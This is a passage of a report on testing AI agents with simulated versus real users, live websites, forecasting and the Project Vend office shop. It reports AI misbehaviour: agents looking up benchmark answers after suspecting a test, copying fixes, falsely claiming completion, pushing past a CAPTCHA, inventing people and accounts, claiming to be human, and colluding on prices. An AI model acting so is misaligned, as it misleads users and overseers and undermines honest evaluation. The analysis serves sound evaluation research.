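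Tests with the simulated customer understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where it never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. They overstated its success on moderately difficult tasks, where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of runs with Americans.

Chance probably explains part of the result on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33), so some tasks probably looked impossible only because of bad luck. But this kind of chance is unlikely to explain the drop on moderately difficult tasks. The agent succeeded on 68% of retail tasks overall with the same simulator, so new runs of tasks that had scored 60% should, if anything, have succeeded slightly more often.

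Within the United States, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with the first group and 39.4% with the second, and the calibration error was 11.7 points for the first and 20.3 points for the second. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The design can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race.

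For participants aged 18 to 34, Seshadri and colleagues also compared countries, and tested whether a less polite simulator would match people better:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) | Change in error with a less polite simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | −5.0 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 | −2.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | −6.2 |
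| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | −4.2 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | +1.0 |

The simulator was least accurate for young AAVE speakers and Indian participants. But some of the error in each row is noise. Forty people did four tasks each, which gives only about 27 conversations per level of difficulty, so even a perfect simulator could show an average error of up to about 8 points. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The dialect gap across all ages is more reliable because it is based on more data.

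The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. Many of the human errors came from misunderstandings or from following only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few of these errors.

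Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and, on average, made the agent appear to perform better than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues found simulators wordier than people, but Seshadri and colleagues found little difference in words per message or in the number of turns. Seshadri's team had removed personality descriptions from the instructions and given every customer the same opening line, which may have made conversations more alike. Participants in both studies were acting out a script, whereas people spending their own money may also bargain with the agent or mislead it.

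### Why the error can't simply be subtracted

Testers can't correct simulated success rates by subtracting the average overstatement, because the error varies between tasks. For participants in the United States, average success was 50.0% in simulation and 45.2% with real people, an overstatement of 4.8 points. Subtracting 4.8 points from the tasks with 60% simulated success gives 55.2%, but the real figure was 39.0%. For the hardest tasks, where simulated success was 0%, it gives an impossible −4.8%, and the real figure was 30.8%. The average difference is small because errors in opposite directions cancel. The calibration error, which ignores direction, is 15.1 points.

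The error also changes with the simulator's prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its polite expressions, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. The fit improved by 5.0 points for under-35 speakers of Standard American English but worsened by 5.5 points for those aged 55 and over. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

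Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to the human rate, but it now expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

The error may also depend on the agent. An agent that always asks customers what else they need gains little from a simulator that provides everything unprompted, whereas an agent that never asks could gain a lot. A simulator could therefore rank the two in the wrong order. Neither study could test this, because people talked to only one agent in each. Testers can use a sample of human conversations to correct the error statistically, but the sample has to cover the tasks, users and agents they want to apply the correction to.

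### Simulators built from real conversations

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models as assistants. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used the models for help with maths problems or writing documents, and asked these people to rate the assistant. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistant in the resulting conversations.

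When a basic prompt told the simulator to reason before each message, it wrote about 90 words per message in maths tutoring, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then added a profile of each user, based on that person's real conversation, which described traits such as message length and how the person gave feedback. They compared the human and simulated ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order. The profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. Simulation with profiles cost less than 3% as much as using people.

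These figures suggest that a simulator can rank assistants fairly well. But a rank correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves are right, and building the profiles requires real conversations. The method also didn't clearly distinguish good assistants from one another. When the best simulators tested 18 models on writing, 17 models received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10.

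A more ambitious approach is to train a model to act as a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that models trained as helpful assistants make poor users because they write complete, orderly messages and rarely end a conversation. They also found that better assistants made worse simulators. They instead trained a base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to write the user's next message, or to end the conversation, based on a short summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far. When the resulting model, UserLM-8b, replaced GPT-4o as the user in coding and maths conversations, a GPT-4o assistant's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

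Naous and colleagues take this fall as a sign of realism, but the score would also fall if the simulator garbled the problem. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b had a USI of 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and it put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did. Agents did worse with it than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its difficulty following complex instructions. Training on real conversations may have taught the model how users write without teaching it to keep to a detailed role.

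Judging whether a simulator is realistic is also difficult. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated conversations for qualities such as human-likeness. Their ratings broadly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.66. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging conversations one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many of them. For example, a rater might not notice that a thousand simulated customers are all equally polite. The paper compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains and found that simulators missed some domain-specific behaviour. It also warns that simulation can produce optimistic results.

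### When a simulator is good enough

A simulator is most useful for comparisons where the expected effect is large and depends little on how customers behave. For example, Yao and colleagues removed the airline's rules from a GPT-4o agent's instructions, and its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Real customers might have changed both figures but probably would not have reversed the result.

Simulators are also useful for finding faults, provided that someone reads the transcripts. An agent that fails with a cooperative simulated customer will not necessarily fail with a difficult real one. On the hardest tasks in *Lost in Simulation*, people sometimes succeeded where the simulated customer never had, and the simulated customer caused many failures.

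Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers who want to make claims about real users test agents widely with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. The testers should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions still hold. Conversations with people cost between $5 and $7 each in SimulatorArena, so 100 of them would cost about $600. That sample could estimate a success rate near 64% to within about 10 percentage points, which would be enough to detect the largest inflation in Zhou and colleagues' study but not to compare several groups of users.

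## Live websites and questions about the future

A tester who wants to replace a simulated customer with a real one has to find and pay people. Switching to a live website is easier, because the tester only has to point the agent's browser at the real site instead of a copy. The tester then loses control over what the pages contain and whether the site blocks the agent.

### How tasks are set and judged

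The older approach is to test agents on copies of websites, as WebArena does. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, provides detailed copies of 11 popular sites, with names such as Omnizon (for Amazon) and Staynb (for Airbnb). In one task, the agent must rebook the last place the user stayed in London and remind the landlord of the earlier visit. When the agent finishes, a program compares the site's stored data before and after the run, and every required change must match exactly. If the task is to find information, a language model marks the answer against a rubric.

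Prices, stock and dates on these copies never change. The agent is already logged in and faces no CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out automated programs. The tester can also turn on slow loading or errors.

The live benchmarks differ from one another mainly in who writes the tasks and who decides whether the agent succeeded.

| Benchmark | Websites | Tasks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 5, copied | 812 fixed tasks | scripts |
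| REAL | 11, copied | 112 fixed tasks | data check, rubric or both |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136, live | 300 tasks, with broken ones replaced | people or a language model |
| BrowserArena | any, live | 109 tasks typed in by users | the user's vote between two agents |
| ClawBench | 144, live | 153 tasks based on sites people use | a language model, with a human run as reference |

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced Online-Mind2Web. They removed tasks that were ambiguous, no longer possible or on sites with strong bot protection. They graded the rest by how many steps a person needed, with up to five for an easy task and at least 11 for a hard one. Two people judged each run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge, an automatic judge that first picks out the task's requirements and the most relevant screenshots, agreed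 with people about 85% of the time.

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used users' votes instead of an answer key. A user typed in a task, two randomly chosen models attempted it, and the user watched both attempts and voted. From these votes, *BrowserArena* estimated a strength β for each model, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>β<sub>j</sub></sup>). This method suits vague requests, but five models form ten pairs, so 109 votes provide only about 11 per pair. When other people judged 25 of the tasks again, their majority matched the original vote 63% of the time, and almost all the disagreement was about ties.

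ClawBench stops the agent's final request before it reaches the site. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the agent's video, screenshots, messages, actions and network traffic, along with the same kinds of records from a person who completed the task.

Scoring on copied sites is easier to repeat but not necessarily more accurate. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which people judged 55% of Claude 3.7's WebArena runs successful, while the benchmark's scripts passed 31%.

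### The gap reported in 2025

In early 2025, developers claimed success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues then ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had people judge the results. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%.

Agents scored higher on WebVoyager partly because its tasks were easier. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the gap does not reflect a move from simulation to reality. To show that the tasks were easier, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge also relied on the agents' closing messages, which sometimes described things the agents had not done.

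Agents do not always do worse on live sites than on copies. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks*, a third-party list of scores, puts Operator at 58% on WebArena, slightly below its live result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41% of REAL's tasks, while agents built on Claude 3.7 scored from 28% to 56% on the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, depending on the harness and the judge. Task difficulty and scoring method can easily affect scores more than whether the site is live or a copy.

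### Scores in 2026

By 2026, some developers were reporting scores above 90% on the same 300 tasks. The *Online-Mind2Web* tracker, which the browser-tools company Steel.dev last updated in April, lists 97% for an agent from Browser Use and 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both figures come from the developers, who used different judges. A third agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 90.5%, and its developer published the results for every task.

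The best independently reproduced result is much lower, but also older. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Princeton researchers, reports 22 runs, the best of which used GPT-5 and scored 42%. The same model scored 32% with a different harness. The group's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, still listed no 2026 models in October 2026 because the researchers had paused updates. The gap between 42% and 97% therefore reflects a year of progress as well as different harnesses and judges, and nobody has published the runs that would separate these effects.

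The choice of judge can change which agent appears to be better. Steel.dev lists scores from Yutori, a company that tested its own agent, Navigator, against several others. Human judges passed 78.7% of Navigator's runs, while WebJudge, an automated judge, passed 64.7%. Claude 4.0 scored higher than Claude 4.5 with human judges (61% to 55%) but lower with WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%).

On ClawBench, where every task ends in an order, application or similar commitment, Zhang and colleagues found that the best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 33.3% of tasks. NAIL Group, which maintains the benchmark, still listed this as the top score in June 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%, although OpenAI reports that it scored 93% on Online-Mind2Web. The gap between those two scores doesn't directly measure how much harder it is to submit a form than to find a page, because GPT-5.4 ran on ClawBench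 in an unfamiliar harness and ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, often after only a few actions. None of these live-web figures includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

Zhang and colleagues' own checks suggest caution about the low scores too. Their judge agreed with human reviewers on 85% of GPT-5.4's runs. However, the judge passed 10 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed about 23, so they passed none of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers more often, on 91.5% of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and the reviewers passed 53, with 47 in common.

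### What the interceptor catches

The blocked request contains exactly what the agent tried to submit, but many runs that passed didn't have one. The interceptor caught a request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, while the judge passed about 215, so at least 104 passes had no captured submission. The scoring rules allow this when the agent has done everything required and the site stops it at an accepted end point.

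A captured request doesn't prove success either. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum and had begun typing the delivery address when the run ended. The shop's checkout page had already sent a request of the expected type with the address empty, which set off the interceptor. In another run, the agent declared a food order correct, but the request it triggered lacked the cart's ID number, so the site could not have accepted it.

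In a second version of the benchmark, a program checks whether the agent's final request has the right form, and a language model then checks whether the contents match the instruction. On Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard in May 2026, the one agent listed had sent a request of the right form in 63 of 130 tasks but had the contents right in only 24, so using the first check alone would have more than doubled its score.

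The audit also covered requests that the interceptor let through. About 178,000 of these could in principle have changed something on a site, and 464 of those contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". Zhang and colleagues inspected the 464 and found that none had completed an order or other irreversible step.

### Which obstacles belong in the score

Live websites have obstacles that copies usually leave out. Testers measuring an agent's ability should count the obstacles that a competent person acting for the user would be expected to deal with. If they want to predict how often customers will get what they asked for, they should count every obstacle the customers' agents will meet.

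Handling pop-ups is clearly part of the ability being tested, because people routinely close cookie banners. Anupam and colleagues gave five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which shows a privacy banner. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that couldn't see screenshots, never noticed the banner, yet it marked its tasks complete more often than any other model. It also had the highest rating from users' votes. The researchers conclude that it misled users, but it could read the page's code, which may have included the text behind the banner. They counted claims of completion without checking the answers, so some claims may have been true. Live pages can also contain prompt injections, which a later section covers.

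A CAPTCHA mostly gets in the way of measuring how well an agent does a task. Site owners use CAPTCHAs to exclude automated programs, so a test that rewarded agents for getting past them would measure evasion. One ClawBench task asked the agent to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow. The agent recognised that it had met a check for bots, tried repeatedly to get through, and then moved to a different rental site, where it submitted nothing. An agent that had stopped and told the user would have received the same score of 0, although most users would prefer that response. Testers should therefore score the response to a CAPTCHA separately from the task.

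Sites also block bots without showing a puzzle, by examining the browser or the way the mouse moves. How often this happens depends largely on the tester's equipment, and Anupam and colleagues accept that another setup might meet fewer blocks. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and found that anti-bot systems had played a part in eight. If the same share applied to all 102 of its failures, blocking would have played a part in about 31, and leaving those tasks out would raise its score from 33% to about 42%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that blocking explains some of the low score, though far from all of it. Testers can report two success rates, one for all tasks and one for the tasks that sites allowed the agent to attempt.

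A changed layout is a fair test of an agent as long as the site still has the feature the task needs, since people cope when a shop moves its search box. If the site has removed that feature, the tester should replace the task, which is now impossible.

Shopping agents have to handle products selling out, but only some scoring rules account for this. A good assistant would report that the requested product had sold out and perhaps suggest another. ClawBench compares the agent's submission with a purchase that a person made earlier, and fails a run when an outside obstacle prevents completion. An honest report would therefore score no better than giving up on the first page. On a copied site, testers can deliberately mark a product as sold out and reward agents that tell the user.

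Scoring the final click raises a similar problem. In seven of the 26 failures, Claude did nearly everything but never pressed the final button. Zhang and colleagues count this as failure because the user had asked for a completed order. But many people would want an agent to check with them before spending their money, and an agent that stopped to ask would also be counted as failing.

### Websites change between runs

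The design and stock of live websites change, and different visitors may see different versions of the same page. A test run on the live web in March is therefore not quite the same test in September, even with identical instructions.

Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference solution. If tasks went out of date at a steady rate over roughly two years, about 15% of those still current would do so every six months (1 − 0.53<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 0.15). If all of these became impossible, an agent that had succeeded on 60% of tasks would score about 51% six months later without having changed. The true fall would probably be smaller, because an agent can often still complete a task after its reference solution goes out of date.

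Xue and colleagues promise to replace broken tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but later agents face different tasks. ClawBench keeps complete recordings, which let a reviewer see what the site showed the agent but can't restore that site for the next agent. Testers can compare two agents by running both on the same tasks on the same day, as a later section describes.

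Some designers avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers don't change. Yang, Liu and colleagues did this in *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark of 437 tasks in which agents have access to the whole internet. Every answer is a short piece of text or a number, and GPT-5 got 46% right on average. Fixed answers make scoring simple and keep scores comparable for longer, but agents may be able to look them up online.

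### When the agent can look up the answer

Contamination usually means that a test's answers were in the model's training data. An agent with live search can also find them during the test. Benchmark developers publish their questions, and people then discuss them, post solutions and upload copies, so a search for the wording of a hard question may return the question with its answer.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found some answers to BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, in published material about the benchmark. In a few cases, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark and recovered the protected answers. Other researchers have found search agents retrieving benchmark answers from public collections of datasets. When this happens, the score measures how well the agent can find the answer key, which may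 take considerable skill but isn't what the tester meant to measure.

Answers can also leak through ordinary software updates. A coding benchmark may ask an agent to repair an old version of a program whose developers have since released the repair. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that agents on its Senior SWE-bench consistently copied fixes from newer releases of software packages, and that the company removed five tasks from the score. The agents could copy these fixes because they had a live connection to the package library, even though the tasks were set in the past.

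Testers can block known sites, search transcripts for signs of copying or keep the answers private. Each measure fails if somebody posts the answer somewhere new. Testers can also replace live search with a fixed collection of documents, an option Zhang and colleagues describe in their review of other benchmarks. This prevents leaks and changes between runs, but the environment is then recorded instead of live.

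### Questions with no answer yet

A tester can also ask about something that hasn't happened yet, such as the probability that a central bank will raise interest rates next month. The answer isn't on any web page or in any model's training data. The agent can read what is known so far, including today's news and betting prices, but it still has to judge what will happen.

A question about the future works as a test only if the outcome is still open. The tester must record the forecast before the event, write down in advance how the question will be settled, and exclude questions that somebody can already answer, such as whether sales rose in a quarter that has ended.

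Several benchmarks test models on questions about the future. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly draws new questions from prediction markets and from data series such as economic statistics. FutureX collects questions from many websites and lets agents search before they answer. Prophet Arena takes its questions from a live prediction market and gives every model the same background material, so that differences in search skill matter less. In ForecastBench's first results, from 2024, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) were more accurate than every language model tested. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about how current models compare with superforecasters.

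The same method would work for the shop agent described earlier. Before each week begins, the agent could forecast how many cans of cola the office will buy, and its input could not contain the answer.

Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

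Lower scores are better. An agent that gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 if the event occurs and (0.7 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

If the event's true probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*f*<sup>2</sup> = (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is smallest when *f* = *p*, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. The second term depends only on the question. Even a forecaster who knew every probability would average 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, but less than 0.05 on events with a 5% chance. An agent that scores 0.10 in spring and 0.15 in autumn may simply have faced less predictable questions in autumn. Asking about the future prevents agents from looking up the answers, but it doesn't make scores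 from different months comparable. For a fair comparison, agents have to forecast the same questions at the same time, or the tester has to adjust for difficulty.

### A hundred questions about one election

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 questions about one national election, such as who will win each region and which party will control each committee. If the polls have underestimated one party everywhere, a forecaster who trusted them will be wrong on many questions at once.

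In the extreme case, the same result settles all 100 questions. An agent that gives each favoured outcome a probability of 0.7 will then score either 0.09 on every question or 0.49 on every question, so its average is no more informative than a single forecast. If each favoured outcome's true chance is 70%, the standard deviation of that average is 0.18. With 100 independent questions of the same kind, it would be 0.018.

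This can easily put a worse forecaster in first place. A second agent that always forecasts 0.9 when the true chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the accurate agent. But whenever the favourite wins, the overconfident agent scores 0.01 and the accurate agent scores 0.09. The overconfident agent therefore comes out ahead 70% of the time on the 100 election questions, but would do so only about 1% of the time on 100 independent questions.

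Real questions about an election are related but not identical. If the scores on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of ρ, the questions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 questions, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about two, and even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only about nine. Adding questions about the same election helps very little. A tester needs many unrelated events, and should calculate the margin of error by treating each event, with all its questions, as one unit. The same applies to the shop, where a public holiday would reduce sales of every drink in the same week.

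### Testing on events that have already happened

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often run backtests, in which the agent forecasts a past event as if it had not yet happened. The tester either chooses a model trained before the event or tells the model to ignore what came later, and limits its search to older pages.

The model may still have information about the outcome. Its training data may extend beyond the date its developer gives, or later training may have added newer facts. Websites update old pages without changing the publication date, and an article from before the election may carry links to recent headlines. The choice of questions can also hint at the answers. A tester who asks in 2026 whether a particular small bank failed in 2023 probably thought of that bank because it failed.

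A leak that affects only some questions can make a forecaster look much better than it is. Suppose an agent scores 0.21 on average without leaks, where lower is better, but 40% of the questions in a backtest leak, so that it gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.99. Its score on those questions is close to zero, which brings its overall average down to about 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.13. On questions about the real future, the same agent would average 0.21 again. The backtest score alone would not distinguish it from an agent that could average 0.13 without leaks.

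Testers can look for such a fall by comparing scores on questions settled before and after the model's training ended. However, the later questions may be harder, and the comparison won't detect leaks through search if they affect both groups. Testers can build a better archive by saving the pages that agents could read while each question was open, then replaying the question without live search. But a model trained after the event may have the outcome in its training data, so every archive becomes less useful as new models appear.

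### Trading as a live test

In LiveTradeBench, language-model agents act on their forecasts by managing portfolios of stocks and prediction-market contracts, using live prices and news. As with other future events, the agents can't look up tomorrow's prices, but here the tester doesn't have to write questions or wait months for an answer. In the benchmark's first comparison, which lasted 50 days in 2025, models that ranked highly in general chat comparisons did not reliably earn more.

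However, profit is a very noisy measure of skill. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5% a year, which would be exceptional, and the standard deviation of its yearly advantage is 10%. Over 50 trading days, its expected advantage is 1%, with a standard deviation of about 4.5%. It would finish ahead of the market about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent with no skill. The test would have to run for 16 years for the expected advantage to reach twice the standard deviation. Holding more stocks doesn't solve this, because they tend to rise and fall together.

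A short contest can also reward an agent for how much risk it takes rather than for its skill. In a falling market, an agent that keeps all its money in cash will beat a skilled one that invests, and in a rising market the most reckless agent may win. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing each agent with a simple portfolio of similar risk and by scoring its individual forecasts as well as its profit.

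If the trades are only on paper, the output channel is still simulated. The agent buys at the displayed price, however large the order, and no other trader reacts. This makes little difference for small orders in large markets. In a small prediction market, a real order could use up the available offers and move the price, so a strategy that was profitable on paper might lose money in practice.

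## Long runs among real people and institutions

Unlike a trading agent, which never meets the person on the other side of a trade, a shop agent deals with the same customers for weeks. They learn how it behaves and change how they treat it. Developers have run the vending business from earlier sections both as a simulation and as a real shop.

### The same business in two forms

Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench so that every step, such as answering an email or placing an order, would be easy, and the length of the run would be the most likely reason for any failure. They found that performance often got worse as runs went on. The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, it includes customers who demand refunds and deliveries that never arrive, and it scores each model by its average final bank balance over five runs.

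Andon Labs, which developed both benchmarks, also helped set up the real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also pay Andon Labs by the hour to restock the fridge.

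The customers, goods and payments were real. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so Andon Labs staff posed as the wholesalers and answered its orders.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | several, compared | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Customers | a demand formula | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff in three cities, then journalists |
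| Suppliers | played by a language model | played by Andon Labs staff | found online, with a person checking purchases |
| Result | best model averaged $2,218 from $500 | lost money | few loss-making weeks by the end |

### What the first customers brought out

Claudius did some of the job well. When a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It noticed when stock was low and reordered. Staff almost immediately tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused.

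But customers soon found they could talk its prices down. Claudius handed out discount codes on request, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. That discount loses money on any item marked up by less than a third. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

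Claudius also sold goods for less than they cost. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and buying a large batch of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Yet when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

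On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When staff told it that a language model couldn't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting with that team in which it learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After that it returned to normal.

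Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode. It suspects that Claude gave the discounts because its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by running the shop with a model trained differently.

### What changed in phase two

Anthropic's second post on the project, *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025), reported that the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. It had expanded to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. The agent could now look up customers and orders in a database, see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers using a web browser, and collect payment before ordering.

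According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple rule that the agent had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so these may have replaced some of the discounts and giveaways. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money despite its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the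 same weaknesses.

Customers still misled the agents. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee, offering no evidence, convinced Claudius that a whole department had voted the same way, and Claudius later announced that a member of staff had been elected to run the company.

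After some months, Anthropic's staff tired of testing the shop. Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases. Kapoor and colleagues report that the journalists got Claudius to give away all its products. The shop's last weeks in the office were therefore quiet partly because of who the customers were and how bored they had become.

### Shops with human staff

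According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the company had by then installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. These customers know more than most people about how to manipulate a language model, and probably enjoy doing it more.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved to larger businesses. Luna, an agent built on Claude, received a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and had to choose the products, design the brand and hire staff. Lichtenberg reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. The company also opened a café in Sweden, which passed an inspection by the labour authorities. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

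Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs and co-wrote the Vending-Bench paper, told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running the original vending machine. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no financial accounts for any of the shops. Petersson also said that the agents did better with the vending machine than with the café and the store, where they must deal with contractors, baristas and city regulators.

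Lichtenberg's colleagues at *Fortune* provided a more independent test. About 25 editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. It resisted better than Claudius had, though the requests were different and more obviously improper. Vendo had more trouble with the number of orders. It lost track of several and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

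### What the simulation had predicted

Vending-Bench gave a fair idea of the shop's routine work. In the simulation, a model could find products, order from wholesalers and keep a machine stocked, and Claudius could do the same in the office. Vending-Bench also showed that an agent capable of every small step could still go wrong over a long run, as Claudius did. One of Claudius's errors was promising to turn up in a blazer, which nothing in the simulation had suggested it would do.

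Testers could not have predicted the discounts from the original Vending-Bench, because it simulates customers with a formula that can't send the agent messages. In any number of runs, no customer would have asked for a code, mentioned the free cola or started a craze for metal cubes. The benchmark therefore measured how an agent sets prices but not whether it keeps to them when someone objects, and keeping to them mattered more to the office shop's profits.

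The cause of the agent's false claim to be human is less clear. It began when the agent invented a conversation, which could also happen in a simulation, and Anthropic can't say whether real customers had anything to do with it.

Vending-Bench 2, the new version of the simulation, incorporates some of these lessons. Epoch AI describes it as building on experience from real deployments. If its results now match those of real shops more closely, that is partly because its developers had already seen the shops. A fairer test would be whether it can reveal a problem before any real shop does.

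The price cartels mentioned earlier are one candidate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on a busy street and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the price floor it had suggested to the others. Claude Opus 5 did best, ending with $11,182 on average. Claudius had no competitor beyond the free staff fridge, so its month in the office couldn't have revealed this behaviour.

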